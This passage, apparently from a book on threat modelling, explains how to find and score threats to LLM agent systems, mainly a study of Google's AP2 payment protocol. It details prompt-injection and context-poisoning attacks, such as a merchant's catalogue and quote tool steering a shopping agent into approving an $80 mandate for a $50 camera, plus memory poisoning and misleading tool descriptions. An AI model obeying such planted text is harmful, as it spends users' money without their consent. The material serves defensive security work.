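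The analysis divides adversaries, which it calls threat actors, into four classes. A malicious user may deny having approved a purchase. A malicious merchant may overcharge, swap items or write a misleading catalogue. A developer or operator, meaning anyone who builds or runs part of the system, could release software with a back door or leak keys. The fourth class, external attackers, covers everyone else. Users, merchants, and developers or operators can also be honest or merely curious, because they appear as victims in other threats.

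This list is shorter than the list of seven roles that agents in general face. A person who secretly uses a partner's phone would presumably be an external attacker, as would a criminal gang. The list also has no separate role for a co-tenant, since two rival shops on one platform are both merchants. A set of 18 capabilities supplies the detail that a longer list of roles would. Fourteen are kinds of access, which an attack requires. The other four are kinds of knowledge, which can't achieve anything alone but make an attack easier or more likely to succeed.

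Aviv and colleagues record whether each actor has a given capability through its normal position, could gain it by compromising something, or doesn't typically have it. The table shows five of the fourteen kinds of access.

| Access | User | Merchant | Developer or operator | External attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sign as the user | By right | Not typical | By compromise | By compromise |
| Sign as the merchant | Not typical | By right | By compromise | By compromise |
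| Watch traffic between agents and tools | Not typical | By compromise | By compromise | From the start, if on the network path |
| Influence software releases | Not typical | By right | By right | By compromise |
| Control a tool server's descriptions and results | Not typical | By compromise | By right | By compromise |

The distinction affects which defences can work. In one attack demonstrated by Aviv and colleagues, a fraudster has a stolen card number and runs a shopping agent on their own computer. Google's reference implementation lets the shopping agent fill in the risk data that accompanies the Payment Mandate. The fraudster enters a low risk score and a false statement that the cardholder has already passed an extra identity check. The credential provider then releases the payment credential, and the payment processor skips the check. Better protection against intruders would not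 help, because the fraudster already has the right to change anything on that computer. The remedy is to accept risk data only if an authorised source, such as the trusted surface, has signed it.

### Surfaces, goals and architectures

An attack surface in this analysis is a point where an actor's capabilities can affect the security of a payment. Seven of the eleven attack surfaces are parts of the running system: the trusted surface, the shopping agent, the merchant's agent, the merchant's ordinary back-end software, the credential provider, the payment processor, and the registry where agents look one another up. Two are channels, one for messages between agents and one for calls to MCP tool servers. The last two are data stores, one for signed records and tokens and one for outside material such as product catalogues.

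The six goals are more specific to payments than the general goals in Chu's grid.

| Goal | Example | Kind of impact for scoring |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised payment | The user never approved the payment | Integrity |
| Manipulated mandate | The signed limits differ from what the user meant | Integrity |
| Stretched authorisation | One approval pays for two purchases | Integrity |
| Breach of confidentiality | An outsider links a person's purchases | Confidentiality |
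| Repudiation | Someone denies a purchase they did authorise | Integrity |
| Blocked payment | An approved purchase never goes through | Availability |

The model has no field for motivation. It can express that a merchant wants a mandate with a higher limit, but not whether the merchant is greedy, close to bankruptcy or acting under threat.

AP2 leaves many design choices to the companies that use it, so Aviv and colleagues also distinguish five architectures. The simplest has one shopping agent and one merchant agent, with no tool servers. In the other four, each side has its own MCP server, each side divides its work among several agents, a marketplace sits between the shopper and many sellers, or both sides share one MCP server. The researchers add an architecture only if it exposes a threat that those already on the list don't. This rule keeps the list short and gives every entry a practical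 purpose, which Nickerson's ending conditions don't guarantee.

A marketplace demonstration shows why the architecture matters. One credential provider serves all the merchants on a platform and stores their customers' payment tokens together, without recording which merchant each token belongs to. A small merchant collects transaction references during its own checkouts and sends them back to the provider, which returns the matching tokens, including one that belongs to a rival's customer. The attacker has only an ordinary merchant's access, and the attack would fail if the provider checked which merchant a token belonged to before releasing it.

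### From combinations to threats

Aviv and colleagues describe each threat as a tuple, an ordered list with one entry for each element:

(actor, surface, capability, architecture, goal)

With the fourteen kinds of access, these elements allow 4 × 11 × 14 × 5 × 6 = 18,480 combinations. Most make no sense. For example, a user doesn't need to influence software releases at the registry to read their own receipts. A single threat can also cover many combinations, because several actors may be able to carry it out through different surfaces. An analyst therefore still has to think of each threat, and then use the tuple to state who could carry it out, where, with what access and for what purpose. The threat applies to a design only if that design has the surface and meets the other preconditions.

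The form is useful for finding neighbouring threats. In the constructed example, the timber fraud is (stranger, mailbox, can send email, one agent with a tool server, payment). Replacing the mailbox with "supplier's website" changes the adversary to someone who can write on that site, most obviously the supplier. The firm's list of six adversaries doesn't include such a merchant.

### MAESTRO's seven layers

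Aviv and colleagues searched for threats systematically using MAESTRO (Multi-Agent Environment, Security, Threat, Risk and Outcome), a framework that Ken Huang published through the Cloud Security Alliance in 2025. It divides an agent system into seven layers, and an analyst looks for threats in each. *Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applies the layers to an agent that watches a computer network for faults and attacks. The last column applies them to the invoice assistant.

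| Layer | In the network-monitoring agent | A threat to the invoice assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Foundation models | The LLM that interprets traffic patterns | The model obeys white text in an attachment |
| 2. Data operations | Pipelines that collect and filter statistics | A false account number enters the memory |
| 3. Agent frameworks | Logic that decides which detection module to call | The software pays a known supplier without asking |
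| 4. Deployment and infrastructure | Servers and the connections between them | A thief copies the payment server's credentials |
| 5. Evaluation and observability | Logs, measurements and dashboards | The log omits which email changed an account number |
| 6. Security and compliance | Logins, access controls and audits | A former employee's login still works |
| 7. Agent ecosystem | Links to human operators and other agents | A tool server sends a misleading tool description |

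Working through MAESTRO's layers leads a team to check components such as the log, which a team thinking about fraudsters might overlook. The layers don't identify who would attack, so that information has to come from the list of actors. Zambare and colleagues confirmed two threats on a prototype. They overloaded the agent by replaying network traffic, and they poisoned its memory by altering its log of past events. Both attacks delayed the agent's updates and increased its computing load. The tests show that threats assigned to the layers can be real, but not that analysts find more threats with MAESTRO than without it.

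Assigning a threat to a layer takes some judgement, since an attack like the timber fraud passes through at least the first three. Aviv and colleagues choose the layer by the object the attack affects, and use layer 1 only when the attack depends on how the model behaves. So a false tool description belongs to layer 7, and misleading text that sways the model to layer 1.

Aviv and colleagues sorted the finished catalogue by what each attack corrupts, rather than by layer or adversary. The categories are the agent's context (10 threats), signing authority (9), trusted software and identities (13), the state of a transaction (9), and the records needed in a dispute (7). Threats that corrupt the same thing tend to have the same fix, so this order is the most convenient for an engineer. They also considered sorting by goal, but this grouped unrelated faults together. Sorting by capability separated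 identical faults that different attackers could reach in different ways. The adversary taxonomy had helped them find and describe the threats, and would help again with the scoring. They also compared the catalogue with the results of a second method.

### Who can have intentions

Aviv and colleagues assign intent only to actors. They treat the shopping agent, the merchant's agent and the registry as attack surfaces, however badly these components behave. If a shopping agent overpays because a merchant planted text in a catalogue, the adversary is the merchant. Tallam and Chu both list a malicious or untrusted agent as a separate class of adversary, which makes it easy to stop the analysis at the agent. Under the AP2 rule, the analyst has to ask who took control of the agent and how. That adversary gains the combined permissions of every component they control. The drawback is that the model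 leaves out agents that go wrong without anyone directing them.

Collusion doesn't get a class either. When actors work together, the analyst combines their capabilities and gives them a shared goal. For example, a merchant can sign checkouts, and an attacker on the network path can watch messages between agents. Together they have both abilities:

{sign checkouts} ∪ {watch traffic} = {sign checkouts, watch traffic}

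Tallam's rule for delegation does the opposite, limiting a chain of agents to the permissions that every agent in it has. The two rules don't conflict, because Tallam's is for deciding what a system should allow and this one is for estimating what its adversaries can do. This rule also avoids the need for a separate class for each group of actors. Four actors can form eleven groups of two or more, so adding a class for each group would expand the list from four entries to fifteen.

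The rule's assumption of a shared goal is weaker than its assumption of combined capabilities. If a criminal blackmails an operator into handing over a key, it is correct to combine their capabilities, but the operator wants only to be left alone and might go to the police if offered protection. A threat model that omits motivations can't represent that opportunity.

### A $50 camera for $80

One of the demonstrations follows a malicious merchant through three linked threats. A user asks a shopping agent to buy a camera for no more than $50 and intends to leave before the purchase. One of the smaller agents that make up the shopping agent compares the proposed mandates with the user's request. Under its original instructions, it had to raise an alarm whenever an amount was above the user's limit or a restriction was missing. A later release changed only the wording of its prompt, and now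 it accepts such differences if the context seems to justify them. The merchant can profit from this change even without having caused it.

The central threat is context poisoning. The merchant writes in its catalogue that a $50 purchase may need authorisation for up to $80, and that the payee will be settled at checkout. The quote tool, which the merchant also controls, returns a range of $50 to $80 and no payee. The shopping agent copies these terms into the open mandates, which then have a ceiling of $80 and no restriction on who receives the money. The checking agent accepts the merchant's explanation. The trusted surface shows the user an expected price of $50 for the camera, with the higher ceiling as headroom, and the user approves because no warning has been raised. The merchant then issues a checkout for the same camera at $80. The shopping agent signs it, and every later check succeeds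 because $80 is within the approved limit.

In the model's terms, the actor is a merchant, the surfaces are the catalogue and the tool channel, and the capabilities are writing the catalogue and controlling a tool server. The architecture has several agents on each side with separate tool servers. The goal is a manipulated mandate, and Aviv and colleagues add unauthorised payment as a second goal if the $80 goes through. That label is debatable, because the user did approve an $80 ceiling, even if for a bad reason.

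The attack fails if any of the three links breaks, and each has its own mitigation. The company should treat prompts as part of the software, with an approved version and a record of every change, and should enforce the alarm rule in ordinary code outside the model. The shopping agent should track the source of each piece of text, so that it can take a price from a merchant's text but never a reason to raise the limit. The trusted surface should display the exact limit, clearly show that no payee is specified, and reject any limit above the user's own.

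The last measure is the most attractive because ordinary code can compare $80 with $50, and no text can change the result. But the trusted surface needs the $50 limit to make the comparison. If it gets the limit from the shopping agent, the merchant may be able to corrupt that number too, so the user should enter it directly.

Aviv and colleagues also wrote a scanner that looks for the threats in a company's code, configuration and test system. On their own test system, it found all six threats they had planted in the design with a shared tool server, but only three of five in the design with several agents. One of the two it missed was context poisoning, so a clean scan wouldn't rule out the camera attack.

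### How AIVSS turns a threat into a number

To rank the catalogue, Aviv and colleagues used version 0.5 of the AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS), which OWASP publishes. It combines two scores from 0 to 10. The first comes from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), a standard way of rating software flaws by how hard they are to exploit and how much damage they do. The second, the Agentic AI Risk Score (AARS), is the sum of ten factors that are supposed to make a flaw worse in an agent. Each factor scores 0 if it is absent, 0.5 if it is partly present and 1 if it is fully present. The formula is:

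AIVSS = ((CVSS + AARS) / 2) × *T* × *M*

*T* depends on whether anyone has exploited the threat, and *M* on the defences in place. Aviv and colleagues set *T* to 0.97 throughout, the value for an attack that researchers have demonstrated but criminals haven't been seen using. They set *M* to 1, which means no defences, because they wanted to rank the threats before any company added its own protections.

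The table shows the factors for context poisoning and for replay, in which someone reuses a mandate that has already served its purpose. A single agent can replay a mandate several times in a row, or several agents can use the same mandate at once.

| Factor | Context poisoning | Replay, one agent | Replay, several agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy of action | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Tool use | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
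| Memory use | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Dynamic identity | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Multi-agent interaction | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Non-determinism | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Self-modification | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Goal-driven planning | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Contextual awareness | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Opacity | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| AARS (sum) | 6.5 | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| CVSS | 8.3 | 8.9 | 8.9 |
| AIVSS | 7.2 | 6.3 | 6.7 |

The score for context poisoning is (8.3 + 6.5) / 2 × 0.97 = 7.178, which rounds to 7.2. The CVSS part reflects an attack that is easy to carry out over a network, needs no special privileges, and seriously damages the integrity of the payment. The score for replay is (8.9 + 4.0) / 2 × 0.97, which rounds to 6.3. Having several agents raises one factor from 0 to 1, which adds 0.485 before rounding and brings the replay score to 6.7.

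AIVSS uses the same bands as CVSS: low up to 3.9, medium up to 6.9, high up to 8.9, and critical from 9.0. Context poisoning is one of the eight AP2 threats that reach the high band in at least one architecture. Replay stays in the medium band however many agents take part. In its guidance for version 0.8 of AIVSS, OWASP recommends treating scores within a band as equal, so the rise from 6.3 to 6.7 shouldn't change priorities.

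Replay has the higher CVSS score of the two but ranks lower, because the formula gives the agent's features as much weight as the flaw. A flaw with the maximum CVSS score of 10 and no agentic factors would score below 5, which is medium. The weighting may help explain why the theft of a signing key is missing from the eight high-risk AP2 threats, although someone who has the user's key can approve anything in the user's name.

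Version 0.8 no longer takes an average. It starts from the CVSS score and lets the agentic factors close part of the gap between that score and 10:

AIVSS = (CVSS + (10 − CVSS) × (*F* / 10) × *T*) × *M*

*F* is the sum of the factors. *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026) dates the new version to 19 March 2026, some months before the AP2 analysis, which still used the old one. With the old factor sums, the new formula gives 9.4 for context poisoning, 9.3 for replay by one agent and 9.4 for replay by several. These figures are rough because the new version also replaces the factor for goal-driven planning with one for how far natural language controls the agent. Still, all three threats would be rated critical, and replay would rise two bands solely because a company had changed versions.

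### Whether different people reach the same score

In DREAD, an earlier scoring scheme from Microsoft, engineers rated each threat from 1 to 10 for damage, reliability, exploitability, affected users and discoverability, then averaged the ratings. The scores were often inconsistent. Microsoft came to consider the scheme too subjective and had stopped using it internally by 2010, according to *Cyber Threat Modeling* (Bodeau, McCollum and Fox, 2018).

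One person had assigned the original AP2 scores, so Aviv and colleagues asked eight others from universities and companies to score a sample of 25 threats. All eight rated the same five threats, and each rated ten more, for a total of 120 ratings. The raters filled in only the eleven CVSS measures and the ten agentic factors. Aviv and colleagues then calculated the scores and compared the resulting bands.

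| Measure of agreement | Result | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Gwet's AC2 | 0.984 | 0.963 to 1.000 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.802 | 0.520 to 0.978 |
| Pairs of raters who chose the same band | 92.3% | 84.6% to 98.0% |

The raters also reproduced the original band in 111 of the 120 ratings. Raw agreement can be high by chance. If 80 per cent of all ratings were medium and the rest high, two people choosing at random in those proportions would agree 68 per cent of the time. AC2 and alpha both correct for chance agreement, and both give partial credit when two raters are only one band apart. AC2 is less sensitive to an uneven spread of ratings. The lower end of the AC2 interval easily exceeded the benchmark of 0.61 that Aviv and colleagues had set, but they acknowledge that the benchmark was designed for another statistic. The interval for alpha starts at 0.520, so it is consistent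 with much weaker agreement.

The bands are also wide enough that two raters could disagree completely about nearly six of the ten factors and still both give a threat a medium score. The result is encouraging for anyone who needs a rough order of work. But the raters received a finished list of threats, the architecture to consider and a common set of scoring rules, so the study doesn't show whether they would have found the same threats. It also couldn't show whether the formula weights the right things.

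### How many people want the result

AIVSS has no term for the number of adversaries who want what an attack would give them. An adversary's access affects the CVSS score, since an attack that requires special privileges counts as harder. An adversary's goal affects the score only through the kind of damage involved, and four of the six AP2 goals count as damage to integrity. Aviv and colleagues don't use an adversary's knowledge to derive the difficulty of an attack. Denise's attack on the joinery firm would therefore probably get the same score as a stranger's.

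The term *T* comes closest. OWASP says it shows how likely someone is to exploit a flaw now, but it measures only whether a working attack exists. In version 0.5 it ranges from about 0.91 for a threat that nobody is known to have exploited to 1 for one that criminals already use. Aviv and colleagues gave all 48 threats the same value, so it did not affect their order.

Suppose that two threats to the invoice assistant have the same AIVSS score and that either would cost the firm £4,800. (The figures are invented.) In a typical year, 300 strangers send the firm an invoice with hidden instructions, and each has a 1 per cent chance of success. The other threat is a dishonest employee at the company that runs the payment server. Someone there tries to rob the firm once in twenty years, and would succeed half the time. The expected losses per year are:

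- strangers: 300 × 0.01 × £4,800 = £14,400
- dishonest employee: 0.05 × 0.5 × £4,800 = £120

The first threat is 120 times as expensive, and the firm would learn nothing of this from the scores.

There is a reasonable argument for leaving the number out. If AP2 succeeds, thousands of merchants and millions of shoppers will use it, and almost every kind of adversary will turn up somewhere. Its designers would gain little by guessing how many there are of each, and their guesses would be far less reliable than the ratings in the study. A company that uses the protocol, however, has particular customers, rivals and former employees. It can take the severity of each threat from a published catalogue but has to judge for itself who might want to carry it out.

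### Starting from the likeliest adversaries

A team can also consider likelihood at the beginning. Intel's *Prioritizing Information Security Risks with Threat Agent Risk Assessment* (2010) introduces TARA, a method that reduces a vast number of possible attacks to "only those exposures most likely to occur". (MITRE has a different method with the same initials.) Intel's method uses three reference lists: its library of adversary archetypes, a list of what those adversaries want and how they usually pursue it, and a list of known weaknesses and the controls that already cover them.

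CIO Wiki's *Threat Agent Risk Assessment (TARA)* sets out six steps:

1. Rank the archetypes by how much of a threat they currently pose to the company.
2. Pick out those that exceed the level of risk the company accepts for the project.
3. Work out what these adversaries want, from their motivations and capabilities.
4. Identify the methods they are likely to use.
5. Find where those methods meet weaknesses that have no control, and rank these exposures by how serious the consequences would be.
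6. Direct the security budget to the exposures at the top.

The AP2 analysis kept every actor to the end and ranked threats, whereas TARA ranks adversaries first and drops those below the cutoff in step 2. This makes TARA faster, which helps a company whose security team is too small to study every attack by every adversary. Many weaknesses will also never interest anyone able to exploit them. TARA includes motivation, which the AP2 model lacks, so it can account for how easily an adversary gives up.

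The joinery firm could go through the six steps in an afternoon. Its list has seven adversaries: the stranger, Denise, the foreman, the criminal in the payment server, the suspicious partner, the competitor and the timber merchant. Suppose the owner decides that only the stranger poses more than an acceptable risk. Strangers want money and send false invoices, so the owner looks at the mailbox and the memory that an email can alter. The firm then locks the account numbers, which is worth the expense.

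### What early pruning loses

Leaving out an adversary does little harm if someone still on the list would use the same route. The firm dropped Denise, but the lock on account numbers stops her as well as the stranger. Of the dropped adversaries, though, only Denise and the competitor share the stranger's channel. By keeping only the stranger, the firm has stopped looking at the chat window, the tool server and suppliers' web pages. It also no longer considers that an attacker might know the payment rule.

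Adversaries who are unlikely one by one may be fairly likely together. If each of the six whom the firm left out has a 3 per cent chance of attacking in a given year, and they act independently, the chance that at least one of them attacks is

1 − 0.97⁶ ≈ 0.17

or about one in six. The owner may have been right about every one of them and still have underestimated the risk of leaving them all out.

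The estimates are also weaker for LLM agents than for older systems, because there is little public data on incidents and a small firm has no history of attacks on an assistant it recently installed. Lack of skill is an especially poor reason to drop an adversary. OWASP points out that AI can turn a published demonstration into a working attack. An adversary dismissed for lack of expertise may be able to buy or generate what they need within months.

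A firm can't rule out some motives by removing archetypes from its list. Casey expects fewer people to act under coercion than for any other reason, but warns that planners must still consider it because it can lie behind almost any kind of threat. For example, a firm might remove "blackmailed employee" as improbable, but someone could still coerce an employee who can approve new suppliers.

The hybrid method that Mead describes also discards unlikely adversaries, but later. While brainstorming, participants must keep even ideas that seem illogical. For each way of attacking the system, they ask whether one of their personas could use it and whether they should add a persona who could. They discard unlikely personas after that, and finish with a formal risk assessment. Because the team has already written down the routes into the system, it can drop a persona and still keep the routes that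 persona might have used.

The AP2 analysis also narrowed its focus, using scores. All 48 threats remain in the catalogue, but the published demonstrations cover only the eight in the high band, which does not include key theft. If a company used only the demonstrations as its guide, the scoring formula would determine its priorities, much as the owner's guesses determined which adversaries the joinery firm considered.

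No team can deal with every threat. The joinery firm is safest if it first lists the routes into the assistant with all seven adversaries in mind, then fixes whatever takes little time or money, and uses likelihood only to decide what to do about the rest. It should also record why it set an adversary aside and what would make it reconsider. For the competitor, the note might read: "An attack is unlikely while all our customers are local. We should look again if we bid for the hospital contract."

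## Comparing what different methods and analysts find

The joinery firm's list of threats contains only what the people who wrote it thought of. The simplest outside check is to have someone else analyse the same system without seeing the first list, and then compare the two lists. If a threat appears on only one list, either the other analyst missed it or it isn't a real threat.

Some comparisons also have a reference set, a list of threats that experts drew up beforehand. A method's coverage is then the fraction of those threats that it finds. Without a reference set, each list can only be a partial check on the other.

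### Three methods and 250 people

In the largest experiment of this kind, the Software Engineering Institute compared STRIDE, Security Cards and persona non grata in 2015 and 2016. *Cyber Threat Modeling: An Evaluation of Three Methods* (Shull and Mead, 2016) describes how partner universities taught the methods to more than 250 people, including beginners and working professionals. Each team learned one method and applied it to either a drone or a program for aircraft maintenance data, then learned another method and applied it to the other system. The researchers used professionals' analyses of the systems as the reference set.

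| Method | Teams | Types of threat found | Agreement between teams | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE | 13 | Fewer than with Security Cards | Low | Few |
| Security Cards | 23 | Almost all, counting every team | Low | Many |
| Persona non grata | 17 | A narrow subset | High | Few |

According to Mead, no method led teams to report a majority of the valid threats. This is compatible with the cards' success because "almost all" describes what the 23 teams found between them. Suppose, for example, that the reference set has 20 types of threat and every team finds eight. If the teams that write personas all find the same eight, three such teams together still find only eight. If each team that uses the cards finds a random eight, the chance that three teams all miss a given type is 0.6³, or about 22 per cent, so together they find about 16 of the 20 on average.

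In this example, a firm that can hold only one session would get the same coverage from either method. With several separate sessions, it would get much more coverage from the cards, but would also have to discard more threats that aren't real.

Some of the cards' breadth may come from the larger number of teams. If each team had a 10 per cent chance of reporting an obscure threat, the chance that at least one team reported it would be 75 per cent with 13 teams and 91 per cent with 23.

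The false positives also depend on which threats the professionals identified. Mead points out that a threat outside their set may be false or "just unusual", and the cards are meant to produce unusual ideas. If the systems had included an LLM agent, a team that worried about white text in an attachment might well have been given a false positive, because few professionals in 2015 would have listed that threat.

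The results with STRIDE seemed to depend mostly on who was in the team and what they already knew. *A descriptive study of Microsoft's threat modeling technique*, an earlier experiment by Scandariato, Wuyts and Joosen, tested STRIDE on 57 final-year master's students in computer science. The Software Engineering Institute's survey of twelve methods describes the students' rate of false positives as moderately low and their rate of overlooked threats as moderately high.

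Shull and Mead mention a possible reason why personas produced narrow results. A team that works on a national security system may picture a foreign state with sophisticated weapons and forget that the same state might get in by a much simpler route. The joinery firm could make a similar mistake with Denise, the invented former bookkeeper, if it thought only about attacks that require her knowledge of the payment rule.

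Shull and Mead call their experiment "just one study" and want others to repeat it before anyone makes strong claims. Many of the participants were still learning, so the results can't tell an experienced team which method would suit it best. The low coverage is more useful as a warning to small firms, whose staff will usually have had less training than these participants.

### Merging the personas of 108 students

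No method had found everything, so the institute's researchers tried pooling many people's work. They asked 108 students on two introductory security courses, in about 30 teams of three or four, to write personae non gratae for a drone system. The researchers then had to merge many overlapping personas into one set.

The researchers first found the terms specific to drones and used them to identify what each persona attacked. They then drew the attacks around their targets. One drawing has the leader of a group of drones in the middle, surrounded by an angry engineer, a greedy and bored pilot, an activist and a famous hacker who wants recognition. Their aims include taking control of the drone and crashing it into a fire. The researchers merged such threats into new personas and checked these for redundancy.

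*Crowd Sourcing the Creation of Personae Non Gratae for Requirements-Phase Threat Modeling* (Spears, 2017) describes combining machine learning and visualisation to do part of the sorting, and calls the study a proof of concept. According to *The Hybrid Threat Modeling Method*, a 2018 post about the institute's research, the software collated the threats and a human analyst used the results to build a single threat model.

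The study shows that merging is feasible but does not show how much it improves coverage. Mead acknowledges that the study used a single scenario and that nobody evaluated the merged example quantitatively. The gain may be modest, because pooling helps when teams find different things, and teams with personas in the earlier experiment mostly found the same types of threat.

The researchers then turned to the hybrid method. Course slides from the Software Engineering Institute (2017) propose a good test of its riskiest step, which is discarding unlikely personas. The researchers would count what the team discarded and check whether any of it was a real threat, using a reference set. In a later trial on a medium-sized project, the managers had the method adapted to their own interests, and Mead reports in *Threat Modeling Research and Machine Learning* that the researchers could draw no general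 conclusions.

### Three methods for generative AI, one small company

The methods in these experiments were older than LLM agents. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, tried three newer methods on a small company's system. The system reads customers' emails and PDF attachments and uses LLM agents to produce market reports. It resembles the invoice assistant, except that it doesn't pay bills.

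The researchers searched the literature, narrowed 337 results to eight suitable papers and chose three methods. The AI-as-a-Service framework lists STRIDE threats for an AI system's data, models, environment and processes. ADMIn covers attacks on datasets, models and inputs. ThreatFinderAI is software that draws on public catalogues such as ATLAS. The researchers applied all three to the parts of the system that use generative AI, then compared the results with an earlier edition of OWASP's Top 10 for LLM Applications.

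| OWASP category | AI-as-a-Service | ADMIn | ThreatFinderAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | No | Yes | Yes |
| Sensitive information disclosure | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Data and model poisoning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unbounded consumption | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Supply chain | No | No | No |
| Improper output handling | No | No | No |
| Excessive agency | No | No | No |
| System prompt leakage | No | No | No |
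| Misinformation | No | No | No |

The tenth category, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, did not apply to this system. Together the three methods found four of the other nine categories, no more than ADMIn found alone. The gaps are serious because strangers can email the system. The timber fraud against the invoice assistant depends on prompt injection and excessive agency, and an analyst who used only the AI-as-a-Service framework might have missed both.

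Part of the difference arises because OWASP's list includes design faults such as excessive agency, while these methods mostly list attacks. An analyst could record that an email might trigger a payment, file it under prompt injection, and never separately note that the agent has permissions it doesn't need. Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues also assigned a threat to a category only when the match was clear, which may have lowered the count. But a method got credit for a category after finding one threat in it, so a method with a "yes" in the table could still have missed many threats in that category.

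Seven members of the company's development team read a report on the results and rated the methods. ThreatFinderAI, the only one with its own software, scored highest on every question. One developer called prompt injection "a real eye-opener". All three methods scored lowest on finding threats that involve people's behaviour. ADMIn scored slightly lower on this question than the other two, and the researchers suggest this may be because the others explicitly consider who might attack. The developers hadn't used the methods themselves, so these ratings are first impressions.

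Because the study involved only one system and one group of researchers, it can't give a general coverage figure for any method. It does show that three methods can agree closely and still miss the same things.

### The AP2 catalogue against STRIDE-GPT

Aviv and colleagues had no expert reference set for the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2), so they compared their catalogue of 48 threats with the output of STRIDE-GPT, a program that uses an LLM to carry out a STRIDE analysis. They chose it over the official MAESTRO tool because they had built the catalogue with MAESTRO and wanted an independent comparison.

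They ran STRIDE-GPT once for each of their five architectures. The input described the protocol's roles, signed records, security properties and transaction stages, but left out the catalogue's titles and examples and all of MAESTRO's terms. The program produced 124 rows, each describing one threat scenario, with 28 for the marketplace design and 24 for each of the others.

A different LLM acted as judge and checked each catalogue threat against all 124 rows. Several rows could jointly support one threat, and one row could support several threats. A full match had to cover the affected component, the failure, its effect on security and any relevant architectural conditions. A partial match covered the central failure and its effect but lacked some detail specific to AP2 or described it too generally. The judge answered "none" if no combination of rows led to the threat.

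| What the attack corrupts | Full | Partial | None | Matched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's context | 4 | 2 | 4 | 6 of 10 |
| Signing authority | 5 | 3 | 1 | 8 of 9 |
| Trusted software and identities | 5 | 4 | 4 | 9 of 13 |
| The state of a transaction | 3 | 3 | 3 | 6 of 9 |
| Records needed in a dispute | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 of 7 |
| Total | 19 | 13 | 16 | 32 of 48 |

STRIDE-GPT did best on signing authority. It did poorly on dispute records, which is a little surprising because repudiation is one of STRIDE's six categories. All 124 rows matched something in the catalogue, so STRIDE-GPT added no new threats.

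### What the comparison measures

STRIDE-GPT matched 32 of the catalogue's 48 entries, or 67 per cent. This suggests that a company that relied on one STRIDE-GPT run for its architecture would miss a good part of what careful researchers had found. The other result, that none of the 124 rows was new, is much weaker evidence than it seems that the researchers had missed nothing.

The two analyses worked from the same description of AP2. Aviv and colleagues acknowledge that sharing the stages and security properties may have increased the agreement. If the description left out a component, neither analysis could find threats to it. An engineer who drew a separate diagram from Google's specification might have noticed something that both missed.

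Rows also matched easily, because a row counted if it supported any of the 48 threats, even partially or together with other rows. For example, a hypothetical row saying that a merchant reuses a mandate after refunding the customer would probably have matched the catalogue's entry for replay, even if refunds needed a check of their own. Thirteen catalogue threats had only partial matches, and the missing details may sometimes have concealed a different threat. The people who decided that no row was new had also written the catalogue.

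Aviv and colleagues checked all 32 positive matches and changed one from full to partial, but they did not check the 16 "none" labels. If the judge overlooked a match among those 16, the true figure is higher than 67 per cent. Two outside annotators, each with five years' experience in cybersecurity, assessed whether each of the 16 threats was valid and distinct from the 32 that had matches. One annotator at first thought that one threat overlapped with another, but they came to agree that all 16 were distinct. This is good evidence that the catalogue isn't padded with duplicates, but it can't confirm that STRIDE-GPT missed the 16, because the annotators did not receive the 124 rows.

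An LLM may also produce different threats each time it runs. With only one run per architecture, it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs, or whether more runs would eventually add anything.

### Estimating what both lists missed

Two overlapping lists can sometimes give an estimate of how many threats are on neither. The method, capture-recapture, comes from counting animals. A biologist catches *n*₁ fish in a lake, marks them and puts them back. Later the biologist catches *n*₂ fish and finds that *m* of them have marks. If the second catch is a random sample of all *N* fish in the lake, the share with marks should be about the same in the catch as in the lake:

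*m* / *n*₂ ≈ *n*₁ / *N*

Rearranging gives the estimate:

*N* ≈ *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

For threats, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the lengths of the first and second analysts' lists, and *m* is the number of threats on both. A larger overlap suggests that the analysts have found a larger share of all the threats.

In a hypothetical example, the joinery firm asks two consultants to examine its invoice assistant separately. One traces the data flows, the other uses Security Cards, and each lists 12 threats. Six threats are on both lists, so the estimated total is 12 × 12 / 6 = 24. Together the consultants have found 12 + 12 − 6 = 18 different threats, which leaves an estimated six that neither found.

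The estimate depends heavily on how the firm compares the lists. Both consultants may have written that a false account number gets into the memory, but one meant through an email and the other through a supplier's website. If the firm decides that two of its six matches were different threats, the estimated number of missed threats nearly triples. If it instead rules out three of the second consultant's unmatched threats as impossible, the estimate halves.

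| What the firm decides | Estimated total | Found so far | Estimated missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| All entries and matches are correct | 12 × 12 / 6 = 24 | 18 | 6 |
| Two of the matches were different threats | 12 × 12 / 4 = 36 | 20 | 16 |
| Three unmatched threats aren't real | 12 × 9 / 6 = 18 | 15 | 3 |

The formula also assumes that the second consultant is as likely to find a threat that the first one missed as a threat that the first one found. In practice, some threats are easier for everybody. Suppose that the assistant really has 30 threats. Each consultant has a 60 per cent chance of spotting each of the 15 obvious ones and a 20 per cent chance of spotting each of the 15 obscure ones. On average each list will then have

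15 × 0.6 + 15 × 0.2 = 12

threats, and the number on both will be

15 × 0.6² + 15 × 0.2² = 6

These results are identical to the firm's, so the formula would still give 24. The firm would believe it had missed six threats when it had missed 12.

Two very different methods can cause the opposite error. Suppose there are 20 threats, ten technical and ten involving people. One consultant finds 80 per cent of the technical threats and 20 per cent of those involving people, and the second does the reverse. Each lists ten threats on average, but they share only 3.2, so the formula gives about 31. The firm would then keep looking for threats that don't exist. Even so, two different methods are the better choice for finding threats, because together these consultants would find 84 per cent of them.

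### Why AP2 comes out at exactly 48

In the AP2 comparison, the catalogue had 48 threats and STRIDE-GPT found 32, all of which were in the catalogue. The formula gives

*N* ≈ 48 × 32 / 32 = 48

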